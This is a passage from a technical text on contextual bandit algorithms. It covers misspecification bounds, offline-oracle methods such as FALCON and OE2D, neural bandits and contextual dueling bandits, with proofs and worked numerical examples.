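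*Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) closed the first two gaps with a constrained version of the coefficient. This version takes the worst regret over all models whose expected squared Hellinger distance from the reference is at most ε², instead of subtracting γ times that distance. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable expected regret lies between T times the constrained coefficient at $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt{T}$ and T times its value at $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\mathrm{Est}/T}$, where Est is the total estimation error. Both bounds allow mixtures as references. If the original coefficient is C/γ, the constrained one is at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt C$, so the upper bound is of order $\sqrt{CT\,\mathrm{Est}}$. When the constrained coefficient is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, the two bounds differ by a factor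 of $\sqrt{\mathrm{Est}}$.

Neither bound is tight for every problem. For K actions without contexts, a refined version of the upper bound has log K as its estimation term and gives $\sqrt{KT\log K}$, but the true rate is the lower bound of $\sqrt{KT}$. For linear losses on the unit ball, Est is about d and the true rate is the upper bound of $d\sqrt T$, while the lower bound is only $\sqrt{dT}$. With 100 features and a million rounds, the upper bound is 100,000 and the lower bound is 10,000. Foster, Kakade and colleagues conclude that an exact answer would require further measures of complexity, and the 2023 paper leaves the question open. For contextual bandits with a finite class, the estimation term is necessary, because the optimal rate of $\sqrt{KT\log|F|}$ includes a $\log|F|$ factor for learning which function in F is true.

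## When the model class is wrong or the predictor is trained in batches

SquareCB's guarantee assumes that the class F contains the true mean loss function and that the oracle predicts well on inputs that depend on the past. Both assumptions often fail in practice. No network gives the exact average rating of every answer to every prompt, and many teams refit their models on stored data instead of updating them after each rating.

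### The price of a slightly wrong class

Foster and Rakhlin relax realizability by allowing a uniform error of ε. Some function $f^\star$ in F must come within ε of the true mean loss for every context and action. With a suitable γ, their Theorem 5 bounds SquareCB's expected regret by

$$2\sqrt{KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)} + 5\,\varepsilon\sqrt{K}\,T.$$

With ε = 0.01 and ten actions, the second term is 0.158 per round, or 158,000 over a million rounds. On a five-star scale, where one star is worth 0.25, a class that is wrong by at most a twenty-fifth of a star weakens the guarantee by more than half a star per round. The first term is 33,000 over the same million rounds for a class of a million functions. More data reduces the first term's average per round but not the second's.

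The factor $\sqrt K$ comes from the choice of γ. The proof first replaces the true losses with $f^\star$, which changes the regret by at most 2ε per round. It then applies the one-round inequality with $f^\star$ as the true function. Exploration still costs 2K/γ per round, but the oracle's squared distance to $f^\star$ can now keep growing. Even an oracle that learned the true means exactly could be ε away from $f^\star$ in every round. Foster and Rakhlin show that the expected total is at most $2\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T) + 4\varepsilon^2T$. After multiplication by γ/4, the misspecification adds γε² per round, and the best γ for the two costs together gives

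$$\min_\gamma\Bigl\{\frac{2K}{\gamma}+\gamma\varepsilon^2\Bigr\} = 2\sqrt2\,\varepsilon\sqrt K \quad\text{at}\quad \gamma=\frac{\sqrt{2K}}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the example, this γ is 447 and each of the two terms is about 0.045 per round. Their sum plus 2ε is 0.109, somewhat less than the theorem's rounded-up constant gives.

Under realizability, γ should grow as $\sqrt T$. With misspecification, it has to level off, because small predicted gaps never become reliable. In a run of 100 million rounds, ignoring the misspecification would mean setting γ to about 12,000. The term γε² would then be 1.2 per round, making the bound vacuous.

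For linear losses, the extra regret from misspecification can depend on the number of features instead of the number of actions. Foster and Rakhlin point out that when there are many more actions than features, known lower bounds show that extra regret of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ per round is unavoidable. This is because a d-dimensional space can contain far more than d nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose each action's features point in a different one of these directions, and one action has a loss 0.1 lower than all the others, which are equally bad. With 100 features, a linear function can match these losses to within about $0.1/\sqrt{100} = 0.01$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. But playing a bad action doesn't help the learner tell which of the remaining actions is good. Until it has tried a large share of the actions, it loses 0.1 per round, which is $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ with $\varepsilon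 = 0.01$ and $d = 100$.

Theorem 5 compares the learner with every possible policy, including those that F does not induce. The companion Theorem 6 lets an adversary choose the losses after seeing the learner's action probabilities, as long as each individual loss stays within ε of $f^\star$. This condition rules out ordinary noise. For example, if a user gives one star or five at random, no single rating is within 0.01 of the mean.

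Bounding the error uniformly by ε is also stricter than necessary. Suppose a network is exact on all but one prompt in a thousand and wrong by 0.5 on that one. Its ε is 0.5, which makes Theorem 5 vacuous, but its root-mean-square error over all prompts is only 0.016. A bound on the root-mean-square error is enough for the proof, which adds up squared errors round by round. The learner must still know the error to set γ. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile, Mohri and Zimmert, 2020) removes this requirement by running several copies of the base algorithm with different guesses of ε and using a second bandit algorithm to learn which copy to follow. This method achieves the optimal dependence on the average misspecification.

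### Competing with the best policy instead

When the class is badly wrong, the function that predicts best may induce a worse policy than another function in the same class. Suppose the true mean losses of two actions are 0.4 and 0.5 in every context, and F contains two functions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Squared distance to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean loss | 0.4 | 0.5 | |
| f | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
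| g | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

The oracle's predictions soon follow g, so SquareCB mostly plays action 2 and loses nearly 0.1 per round, although f's policy would play the right action. An agnostic learner compares the losses of policies instead of the accuracy of predictions, so it would find f's policy better.

Exp4 does this for arbitrary contexts and losses, but it has to list every policy. The algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues avoids the list, but it requires context-loss pairs to be drawn independently from one distribution. The problem is harder when the losses can change arbitrarily over time, for instance because users' tastes drift. Earlier oracle-based methods for that case had regret of order $T^{3/4}$, later improved to $T^{2/3}$, even with independent contexts.

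Banihashem and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits*, reach the rate $\sqrt T$. For N policies, their expected regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{KT\log(2N)}\;\log(2KT).$$

Their algorithm scores each policy by adding up its inverse-propensity estimates of past losses and negating the total. It then perturbs the scores and picks the policy with the highest one. To perturb them, it draws a random number of extra contexts and gives each action in each of them a random bonus or penalty, which counts for every policy that would choose that action there. With ten actions, a million rounds and a million policies, the algorithm draws about 70 extra contexts on average. The noise makes the choice of policy less sensitive to any single observation. The proof needs this stability because one estimated loss can be very large when the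 action was unlikely. Too much noise would outweigh the data, so the algorithm chooses a separate noise scale for each context and action by minimizing a convex function of the past observations.

The oracle takes a list of contexts with a cost for each action and returns the lowest total cost of any policy. It doesn't need to return the policy. To find which action the best policy takes in the current context, the algorithm lowers the cost of one action in that context by 1 and checks whether the lowest total cost also falls by 1. Doing this for each of the K actions takes K calls.

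The method does not assume realizability, but it needs independent contexts, the ability to draw extra ones from the same distribution, and an exact oracle. An adversary may choose the losses, but only before the first round, so the method does not cover users who react to earlier answers.

The number of oracle calls is polynomial in T, K and log N, but of very high degree. In the example above, the proof's parameters require about $10^{103}$ gradient steps per round to find the noise scales, and the bound on oracle calls is roughly the square of that. The regret bound also has a large logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants, it is about 200,000 over a million rounds, compared with about 52,000 for an earlier bound of $T^{2/3}(K\log N)^{1/3}$, and it becomes the smaller of the two only after tens of billions of rounds. The result settles, up to logarithms, what rate an oracle-efficient method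 can reach in this setting, but Banihashem and Hajiaghayi's method is not a practical substitute for SquareCB.

### FALCON and a handful of refits

An offline regression oracle takes n independent examples from one distribution and returns a function $\hat f$. It guarantees a bound E(n) on the mean squared distance between $\hat f$ and $f^\star$ on new examples from the same distribution. For a finite class, least squares achieves E(n) of order log|F|/n. Many more classes have offline guarantees than online ones. For thresholds on an interval, for example, no online oracle can guarantee regret below T/4, but an offline oracle has error of order log n/n.

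When Foster and Rakhlin published SquareCB, they left open whether a reduction to an offline oracle could achieve optimal regret. *Bypassing the Monster* answers yes for independent contexts. Its algorithm, FALCON, uses the same action rule as SquareCB but divides the rounds into epochs. At the start of each epoch after the first, it:

1. fits $\hat f$ to the data from the previous epoch only,
2. sets γ to about $\sqrt{K/E(n)}$, where n is the number of rounds in that previous epoch,
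3. applies inverse gap weighting to $\hat f$ in every round of the new epoch, without any updates.

If each epoch ends at twice the round where the previous one ended, FALCON makes about log T fits. If T is known in advance, epoch m can end at round $2T^{1-2^{-m}}$, and about log log T fits are enough. Here is the second schedule for ten actions, a million functions and a million rounds, ignoring constants.

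| Epoch | Last round | Training examples | γ | Rounds × K/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | none (uniform play) | – | – |
| 2 | 63,000 | 2,000 | 38 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 356,000 | 61,000 | 211 | 14,000 |
| 4 | 843,000 | 292,000 | 460 | 11,000 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 488,000 | 594 | 3,000 |

The last column gives the order of the regret in each epoch. Including the first epoch, the total is about 45,000 with four fits, while the doubling schedule gives about 41,000 with 19 fits. SquareCB updates its predictor a million times. Both schedules have regret of order $\sqrt{KT\log|F|}$, up to logarithmic factors.

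The reduction also works for infinite classes and for oracles that don't use least squares, so any improvement in offline regression carries over to decision regret. For instance, if the offline error falls as $n^{-2/(2+p)}$, regret grows as $T^{(1+p)/(2+p)}$ for every p, which matches the lower bound in Theorem 2.

### Why rarely played actions do no harm

FALCON's oracle guarantee covers the actions the learner played in the previous epoch, not the ones it is playing now as in SquareCB, so the analysis has to account for the mismatch. An action with probability 0.001 in the previous epoch contributes few examples, so $\hat f$ may be badly wrong about it.

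Take any policy π, and let $R(\pi)$ be its true average regret and $\hat R_m(\pi)$ the regret that the function of epoch m predicts for it. If the previous epoch played π's action in context x with probability $p(\pi(x)\mid x)$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the error in π's average loss by

$$\sqrt{V(\pi)\,E(n)},\qquad V(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\Bigl[\frac{1}{p(\pi(x)\mid x)}\Bigr].$$

Inverse gap weighting keeps $1/p$ at or below K plus γ times the predicted gap. Averaging over contexts gives

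$$V(\pi)\le K+\gamma_{m-1}\hat R_{m-1}(\pi).$$

The learner therefore has poor data about a policy only if the previous function predicted large regret for it. If that prediction was roughly right, the policy is bad, and a moderate error doesn't make it look good.

An induction over epochs makes this precise. Since E(n) is about $K/\gamma_m^2$, the error is at most about $\sqrt{V(\pi)K}/\gamma_m$, which is at most $V(\pi)/(8\gamma_m)+2K/\gamma_m$. Substituting the bound on V(π) bounds the error by a fraction of the policy's regret plus a constant times $K/\gamma_m$. True and predicted regret then stay within a factor of 2 of each other, up to a term of order $K/\gamma_m$. The distribution FALCON plays has predicted regret below $K/\gamma_m$, so its true regret is also of order $K/\gamma_m$.

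Agarwal and colleagues enforced these same two conditions, low estimated regret and enough data on every promising policy, through repeated calls to a classification oracle. FALCON's action rule satisfies both for all policies at once, including those that F does not induce, without computing a distribution over policies.

### Where independent contexts come in

Within an epoch, the function is fixed, so each context has a fixed action distribution. If the contexts are independent, the examples are too, and the offline guarantee applies. The next epoch's contexts should also come from the same distribution, because the error bound is an average over it.

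Training in batches can fail when the users change language. Suppose a run lasts about a million rounds, with all prompts in English for the first half and in French afterwards. F contains $f^\star$ and a function g that agrees with it on English prompts but swaps the losses of the two candidate answers on French ones. Both fit the English data equally well, so the offline oracle may return g. If the last epoch starts at the switch, FALCON then plays the wrong answer in nearly all of its 524,000 rounds. With a gap of 1/4 between the answers, this adds about 130,000 to the regret. Exponential weights would have a total squared error of at most 2 log 2, or about 1.4, on noiseless losses, because it updates after every French prompt.

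More frequent refitting would repair this case, but with adversarial contexts it gives no general guarantee.

### OE2D and the offline coefficient

FALCON and SquareCB both choose actions by inverse gap weighting, but FALCON's analysis resembles that of policy-search methods, while SquareCB's rule comes from the one-round game behind the decision-estimation coefficient. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) explains why the same rule works in both. Its framework, OE2D (Offline Estimation to Decisions), keeps FALCON's epochs and replaces inverse gap weighting with a more general optimization problem, which also handles large action sets.

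The problem uses a measure of coverage. Let p be the distribution from which the learner draws its actions and q a distribution we would like to evaluate, such as one that always plays a given action. For a class G of possible loss functions in the current context, the coverage of q by p is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)=\sup_{g,g'\in G}\frac{\bigl(\mathbb E_{a\sim q}[g(a)-g'(a)]\bigr)^2}{\nu+\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\bigl[(g(a)-g'(a))^2\bigr]},$$

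where ν is a tiny constant such as 1/T. It measures how large an error on q can be, relative to the squared error on data from p. Smaller values are better. When the actions are unrelated, the coverage of an action with probability 0.01 is at most 100.

The decision-offline estimation coefficient combines coverage with predicted regret. For predicted losses $\hat y$ it is

$$\mathrm{doec}_\gamma=\min_p\max_q\Bigl\{\mathbb E_{a\sim p}[\hat y_a]-\mathbb E_{a\sim q}[\hat y_a]+\frac1\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)\Bigr\}.$$

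For K unrelated actions we can solve this by hand. Use 1/p_a as the coverage of action a, and let $u_a$ be its predicted gap. The learner then minimizes the largest value, over all a, of

$$\sum_{a'}p_{a'}u_{a'}-u_a+\frac{1}{\gamma p_a}.$$

The average of these values with weights $p_a$ is exactly K/γ for every distribution p, because the gaps cancel. The largest value is therefore at least K/γ. It equals K/γ when all the values are the same, which requires $1/(\gamma p_a)$ to be $u_a$ plus a constant. Solving for the probability gives

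$$p_a=\frac{1}{c+\gamma u_a},$$

with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the variant of inverse gap weighting in Foster and Rakhlin's monograph, apart from the scaling of γ, so OE2D reduces to FALCON in this case.

In general, a distribution that attains the coefficient has predicted regret of at most $\mathrm{doec}_\gamma$. It also covers each q to within γ times the sum of the coefficient and q's own predicted regret. The induction for FALCON uses only these two properties. If the coefficient is at most D/γ, Qin and Zhang prove regret of order $\sqrt{DT\log|F|}$ for finite classes, up to logarithmic factors and again with about log T fits. Their proof bounds the regret in each context by the fits' squared errors in that context, so accurate predictions for one kind of user give good decisions for that kind of user, even if predictions for other users are poor.

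For losses that are linear in d features, D equals d. In the example with 20 features and a million functions, the bound is then 17,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants. If a link function turns the linear score into a mean, the bound grows by the ratio of the link's largest slope to its smallest, which is about 1.27 for the logistic link with scores between −1 and 1. For the smoothed benchmark, D is 1/h. OE2D is the first method with an offline oracle to reach the optimal rate for this benchmark, and Qin and Zhang report that it performed competitively with the corresponding online method in their experiments.

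### Finding a distribution with good coverage

Computing the exact coverage can be hard because it requires a search over pairs of functions. Qin and Zhang therefore allow any upper bound that is easier to compute, such as $1/p_a$ above. They also give a general procedure for finding p. It starts with no probability on any action, then repeatedly finds the benchmark distribution with the worst coverage relative to its predicted regret and adds a little of that distribution to p. It stops when no distribution exceeds a threshold, and any probability left over goes to the action predicted to be best.

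The procedure's guarantee depends on the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which adds up how poorly the earlier distributions in a sequence cover each new one. For some classes this makes the guarantee far too pessimistic. One example has about a million actions, one of which is best, and 20 further actions whose losses encode the best action's number in binary. A sequence that never includes the 20 informative actions can run for a very long time, so the sequential coefficient is at least 262,000 when ν is small enough. A learner that chooses its own actions can try the informative ones. Qin and Zhang show that the offline coefficient is then at most of order $\sqrt{20/\gamma}+20/\gamma$. Ignoring constants, this gives regret of about 65,000 over a million rounds, while the bound from the sequential coefficient is vacuous.

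### From the offline coefficient to the online one

The online coefficient subtracts the prediction error on the actions the learner is about to play. An offline oracle does not bound that error, because its data came from an earlier distribution. Coverage avoids this problem by comparing functions in the class with each other instead of using the error of the current fit.

Qin and Zhang's Theorem 4 links the two. If a distribution p shows that the offline coefficient is at most V, the same p shows that the online coefficient is at most

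$$V+\frac1\gamma+\gamma\nu.$$

The proof resembles the one-round inequality. Let f be the true losses, $\hat y$ the predictions of a function in the class, and D the expected squared error under p. The regret of p against q is the predicted difference plus the prediction errors under p and q. The error under p is at most $\sqrt D$, which is no more than $\gamma D/2+1/(2\gamma)$. By the definition of coverage, the error under q is at most

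$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)\,(\nu+D)}\;\le\;\frac1\gamma\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)+\frac\gamma4(\nu+D).$$

The predicted difference and the coverage term add up to at most V. The terms in D add up to less than the γD that the online coefficient subtracts.

A rule designed for batch training therefore works almost as well with an online oracle. The theorem does not prove the converse. Qin and Zhang also leave open whether a large offline coefficient forces every algorithm to have high regret.

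Qin and Zhang extend OE2D to data that break its assumptions. If an adversary corrupts the observed rewards in up to C rounds, the regret is of order $\sqrt{DT(C+\log|F|)}$. With ten unrelated actions and 1,000 corrupted ratings in a million, that is about 100,000, compared with 12,000 for clean data. They treat misspecification similarly. They also allow the distribution of contexts to drift, as long as its density stays within a factor A of a fixed base distribution. The regret then grows by a factor of $A^{3/2}$, which is 8 for A = 4. They say this is the first guarantee for an offline-oracle method beyond independent contexts. It doesn't cover the switch from English to French, because French prompts had probability zero before the switch.

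### Building an online predictor from offline fits

When contexts are adversarial, building an online oracle for SquareCB from a sequence of offline fits takes more than using the latest fit, because each refit can choose a predictor that is wrong on the next context.

The whole history of fits contains more information than the latest fit alone. When there is no noise and each fit is exact on past inputs, a learner can keep all functions in F that agree with the fits so far and predict with the majority. If the functions take values 0 and 1, every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining functions, so with a million functions the learner makes at most 19 mistakes on any sequence of inputs. But it has to keep track of every function, which the oracle was supposed to make unnecessary.

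Foster, Han, Qian and Rakhlin (2024) prove in *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* that this pattern holds in general for learners that see the data only through the outputs of an arbitrary offline estimator. Such learners can achieve near-optimal online error with unlimited computation, but no efficient method can do this for every class. However, when the task is to estimate the full distribution of the outcome given the input, an efficient conversion exists whenever any efficient online algorithm exists.

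FALCON and OE2D avoid this obstacle because they don't require an online guarantee. If the contexts are independent, a team can refit a network just a few times and the proof still holds, provided the fitted network meets the offline error bound. If the contexts can depend on the learner's earlier actions, an efficient method needs a model class with more structure.

### Neural networks trained online

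During training, the weights of a very wide network move only slightly from their starting point, so the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights and the loss is almost convex. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb et al., 2024) uses this to prove regret bounds for networks trained by online gradient descent.

The standard argument gives the same rates as gradient descent on linear classes, with oracle regret of order $\sqrt T$. Deb and colleagues improve the oracle regret to order $\log T$ by adding a small random perturbation to the network's predictions. A wide network has many settings of the weights that fit equally well, but with the perturbation, the loss has a single minimum and grows quadratically around it. Decision regret then falls to order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithms. For ten actions and a million rounds, this lowers the bound from 100,000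 to 3,200, ignoring constants and logarithms. With log loss and FastCB's rule, they also get a regret bound that shrinks with the best policy's loss.

The contexts need not be independent, but the proof requires the network's width to grow as a polynomial in T. It also requires the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel matrix, which records the similarities between all the inputs, to be bounded away from zero. If two inputs are identical, two rows of the matrix are equal and the smallest eigenvalue is zero. A user who repeats a question and gets the same answer would therefore violate the condition, and one who rephrases it slightly would bring the eigenvalue close to zero.

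Deb and colleagues report that their methods consistently outperformed earlier neural bandit algorithms on several datasets, and that the version with log loss did best. This agrees with Foster and Krishnamurthy's comparison, in which most of the gain over ordinary SquareCB came with the change of oracle. Neither experiment tests whether networks of ordinary width satisfy the conditions in the proofs.

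## Learning from comparisons between two actions

Users often find it hard to rate an answer on a fixed scale, and two users may mean different things by three stars. They can more easily say which of two answers is better. Comparisons can also come from behaviour alone. For example, a search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods into one list and count the clicks on each method's results, which costs much less than asking experts to judge relevance.

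In each round of a contextual dueling bandit, the learner sees a context, picks two actions, and observes only which of them won. For example, the assistant shows two candidate answers to a prompt and asks the user to choose between them. The learner may pick the same action twice, but then the result is a coin flip and carries no information. From here on we use rewards, so higher numbers are better.

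### Preference functions and link functions

A preference function $f(x,a,b)$ takes a context and two actions and gives a positive number if the first action tends to win and a negative number if it tends to lose. Swapping the actions flips the sign, so $f(x,a,b) = -f(x,b,a)$. A link function σ turns the preference value into a probability:

$$\Pr(a \text{ wins against } b \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(f^\star(x,a,b)\bigr),$$

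where $f^\star$ is the true preference function. The two win probabilities must add up to 1, so $\sigma(d) + \sigma(-d) = 1$.

The simplest link is $\sigma(d) = (1+d)/2$ for d between −1 and 1. The preference value is then the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, or the win margin. An answer that wins 60% of the time has a margin of 0.2. If we code a win as 1 and a loss as −1, the margin is also the mean outcome, so an oracle that minimizes squared error can estimate it directly. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) uses this link. Realizability now means that F contains the true preference function.

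*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) allows other links. Its main example is the Bradley-Terry model, in which every action has a reward $r^\star(x,a)$, the preference value is the difference $d = r^\star(x,a) - r^\star(x,b)$, and the link is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-d})$. An action with reward 2 beats an action with reward 1 about 73% of the time.

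Under Bradley-Terry, the win probabilities for some pairs determine those for others. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, both reward differences are 1. The difference between A and C is then 2, so A must beat C 88% of the time. With ten actions, nine reward differences determine the win probabilities for all 45 pairs.

General preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of users rank answer styles in the order brief, detailed, funny, another third rank them detailed, funny, brief, and the last third rank them funny, brief, detailed. Every user has a consistent ranking, but two thirds of users prefer brief to detailed, two thirds prefer detailed to funny, and two thirds prefer funny to brief. No rewards can produce this pattern, because the three reward differences around the cycle would all have to be positive, but they must add up to zero. If all pairs appear equally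 often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the three styles the same reward and predicts a probability of one half for every comparison.

Sekhari and colleagues rule out cycles by assuming transitivity, which means that if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C. Saha and Krishnamurthy don't need this assumption.

### What comparisons can identify

Under Bradley-Terry, adding the same number to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change any win probability. Comparisons therefore determine the rewards only up to a shift, which can differ between prompts. The shift doesn't change which answer to a prompt is best, so it doesn't matter for choosing among the candidates. But comparisons can't show whether both answers were good or both were bad, or whether the assistant handles refund questions better than jokes.

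Learning can be easier without the missing information. In the earlier example where users' moods made ratings unpredictable, the mood cancels out when two answers are compared, so the oracle only has to learn the constant difference between them.

Guarantees for learned rewards reflect this limit. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network on comparisons and bounds the network's error only for the difference between two rewards in the same round.

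### The cost of a flat link

An oracle for Bradley-Terry preferences usually minimizes log loss. If the predicted reward difference is $u$, this loss is $\log(1+e^{-u})$ after a win and $\log(1+e^{u})$ after a loss. To compare rewards, a learner needs a guarantee that a small excess log loss implies a small error in $u$.

Let v be the true difference and let $\Phi(u) = \log(1+e^u)$. The expected excess log loss is

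$$\Phi(u) - \Phi(v) - \sigma(v)(u-v).$$

The slope of Φ is σ, so this is the gap between Φ and its tangent at v. If the slope of σ itself is at least c between u and v, then Φ curves upward at least as fast as a parabola with that curvature, and the gap is at least $(c/2)(u-v)^2$. Adding up the rounds gives

$$\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^T (u_t - v_t)^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\log}(T),$$

where $\mathrm{Reg}_{\log}(T)$ is the oracle's regret under log loss. The slope falls quickly as the reward difference grows:

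| Reward difference | Win probability | Slope of the link | 2 / slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 | 301 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 44,000 |

With an oracle regret of 14, the total squared error is at most about 140 if all differences are between −1 and 1, but at most about 4,200 if they are between −5 and 5. Sekhari and colleagues prove a version of this bound that holds with high probability and has an additional term that grows as $1/c^2$. This term is almost 900 times larger for the wider range.

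Estimating rewards does take more comparisons when one answer is far better than the other, because lopsided comparisons carry little information about rewards. An answer with a lead of 5 wins 99.3% of the time, and one with a lead of 6 wins 99.8% of the time. Telling these apart takes several hundred comparisons, whereas telling a lead of 0 from a lead of 1 takes about five. However, a learner may not need to distinguish a bad answer that is worse by 5 from one that is worse by 6, and a method that predicts win probabilities instead of rewards can avoid most of the extra comparisons, as we show below.

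### Measuring regret without rewards

When preferences can be cyclic, there may be no best action to compare with. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys several substitutes used in dueling-bandit research. A Condorcet winner is an action that beats every other action more than half the time. If one exists, its average margin against the learner's two actions is a natural measure of regret. The cycle of answer styles has no Condorcet winner.

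A Borda winner, the action with the highest chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, always exists, but its identity can depend on how many near-copies of an action are available. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and with C, and B always beats C. A's average is 60% and B's is 70%, so B is the Borda winner. If we add three near-copies of B, which tie with B and with each other, B's average falls to 58% while A's stays at 60%, so A becomes the Borda winner. Saha and Krishnamurthy consider this sensitivity to near-copies undesirable in contextual problems and use a different benchmark.

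Their measure is best-response regret. Let $p_t(b)$ be the probability of getting action b if we pick one of the learner's two actions at random. With $f^\star$ measured as a win margin,

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{BR}}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{a}\sum_{b} p_t(b)\,f^\star(x_t,a,b).$$

In each round, the learner's opponent knows the true preferences and the learner's action probabilities, but not which action is drawn. It picks the action most likely to beat the learner's. A regret of 0.1 in a round means that the opponent's action would win 55% of the time.

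Under Bradley-Terry, the best response is always the action with the highest reward, which is also the Condorcet winner if it is unique. For general preferences, best-response regret can be larger than regret against a Condorcet winner. Suppose A has a margin of 0.1 over both B and C, but B has a margin of 0.8 over C. A learner that always plays C has a per-round regret of 0.1 against A, the Condorcet winner, but a per-round best-response regret of 0.8, because B beats C by more than A does.

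Policy regret, which Dudík and colleagues introduced in 2015, compares the learner with a single policy from a class Π, fixed for the whole run. Suppose every round has the same context and the learner cycles through brief, detailed and funny answers, showing two answers of the same style each time. Any fixed style wins one round in three, loses another and ties the third, so policy regret stays close to zero. The best-response regret is 1/3 in every round, because the opponent can pick a new style each time.

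Saha and Krishnamurthy show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, policy regret is at most best-response regret plus $\sqrt{T\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}$, up to a constant. For a million policies, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, this extra term is about 4,300. A small best-response regret therefore guarantees a small policy regret. Best-response regret is the stronger measure, but it is harder to keep low. A learner can always keep policy regret low, even when F doesn't contain the true preference function, but in that case it can't in general keep best-response regret low. An assistant doesn't face an opponent that exploits its habits, so low policy regret may be enough in practice.

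### Why the learner has to randomize

Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure as the answer styles, except that the winner of each pair is certain. Each entry of the matrix is the row action's margin against the column action.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the learner picks its two actions without randomizing. If it picks rock and paper, the opponent plays paper, which beats rock and ties with paper, for an average of 1/2. The opponent can get the same average against any two different actions. If the learner picks rock twice, paper wins both comparisons, for an average of 1. A learner that doesn't randomize therefore has a regret of at least 1/2 per round, or 500,000 over a million rounds, even if it knows the matrix exactly.

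If the learner plays each action with probability 1/3, any response wins, loses and ties equally often, and the regret is zero. In game theory, such a distribution is a Nash equilibrium. Every preference matrix has at least one, because a game is always fair when both players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss. But the regret must be defined using the learner's probabilities, because using the actions drawn would make it at least 1/2 per round again.

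### MinMaxDB step by step

Dudík and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve the optimal regret for contextual comparisons. Their own optimal method had to list all policies, and their efficient method explored at a fixed rate and had regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Saha and Krishnamurthy answer the question under realizability with MinMaxDB, which adapts SquareCB. In each round it:

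1. queries the oracle for the win margin of every pair of actions and arranges the predictions in a K × K matrix Y, with $Y_{ba} = -Y_{ab}$ and zeros on the diagonal,
2. finds a distribution p over the K actions that satisfies, for every action i,

$$\sum_{b} Y_{ib}\,p_b + \frac{2}{\gamma\,p_i} \;\le\; \frac{5K}{\gamma},$$

3. draws both actions independently from p,
4. observes the winner and updates the oracle with the context, the two actions and the outcome.

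The sum in the constraint is the predicted margin of action i against the learner's distribution p. If the oracle predicts that i will do well against p, the learner must play i often enough to keep $2/(\gamma p_i)$ small. If it predicts that i will do badly, the learner can play i much less often. The left side is convex in p, so standard methods find a solution in time polynomial in K. For ten actions, the oracle must make 45 predictions per round.

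For the three answer styles, the predicted margin in each pair is 1/3 for the winner and −1/3 for the loser. Under uniform play, the margins cancel for every action and the left side of the constraint is 6/γ, below the limit of 15/γ. Now suppose γ is 1,000 and the learner plays brief with probability 0.6 and the other two with 0.2 each. Funny answers then have a predicted margin of (0.6 − 0.2)/3, or about 0.133. Adding 2/(γp) = 0.01 gives 0.143, which exceeds the limit of 0.015, so the constraint rules out this distribution. As γ grows, the learner's play has to come closer to an equilibrium of the predicted game.

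### The one-round bound

Let $f_{ib}$ be the true margins in the current context, and let D be the expected squared error of the oracle on the pair the learner plays:

$$D = \sum_{a,b} p_a\,p_b\,(Y_{ab}-f_{ab})^2 .$$

The best-response regret of p is at most $5K/\gamma + (\gamma/4)D$. To prove this, take any response i and split its true margin against p into a prediction and an error:

$$\sum_b p_b f_{ib} = \sum_b p_b Y_{ib} + \sum_b p_b\,(f_{ib}-Y_{ib}).$$

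For any number z, completing the square gives $z \le (\gamma/4)\,p_i z^2 + 1/(\gamma p_i)$. Applying this to each error, with weight $p_b$, bounds the last sum by

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\sum_b p_i\,p_b\,(f_{ib}-Y_{ib})^2 + \frac{1}{\gamma p_i} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{4}D + \frac{1}{\gamma p_i}.$$

By the constraint, the predicted margin is at most $5K/\gamma - 2/(\gamma p_i)$. The term $-2/(\gamma p_i)$ more than offsets the extra $1/(\gamma p_i)$, so the bound follows.

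We still have to show that some distribution satisfies all K constraints. Consider a game in which the learner picks p, an opponent picks a distribution q over the constraints, and the learner pays

$$\sum_i q_i\Bigl[\sum_b Y_{ib}\,p_b + \frac{2}{\gamma p_i}\Bigr].$$

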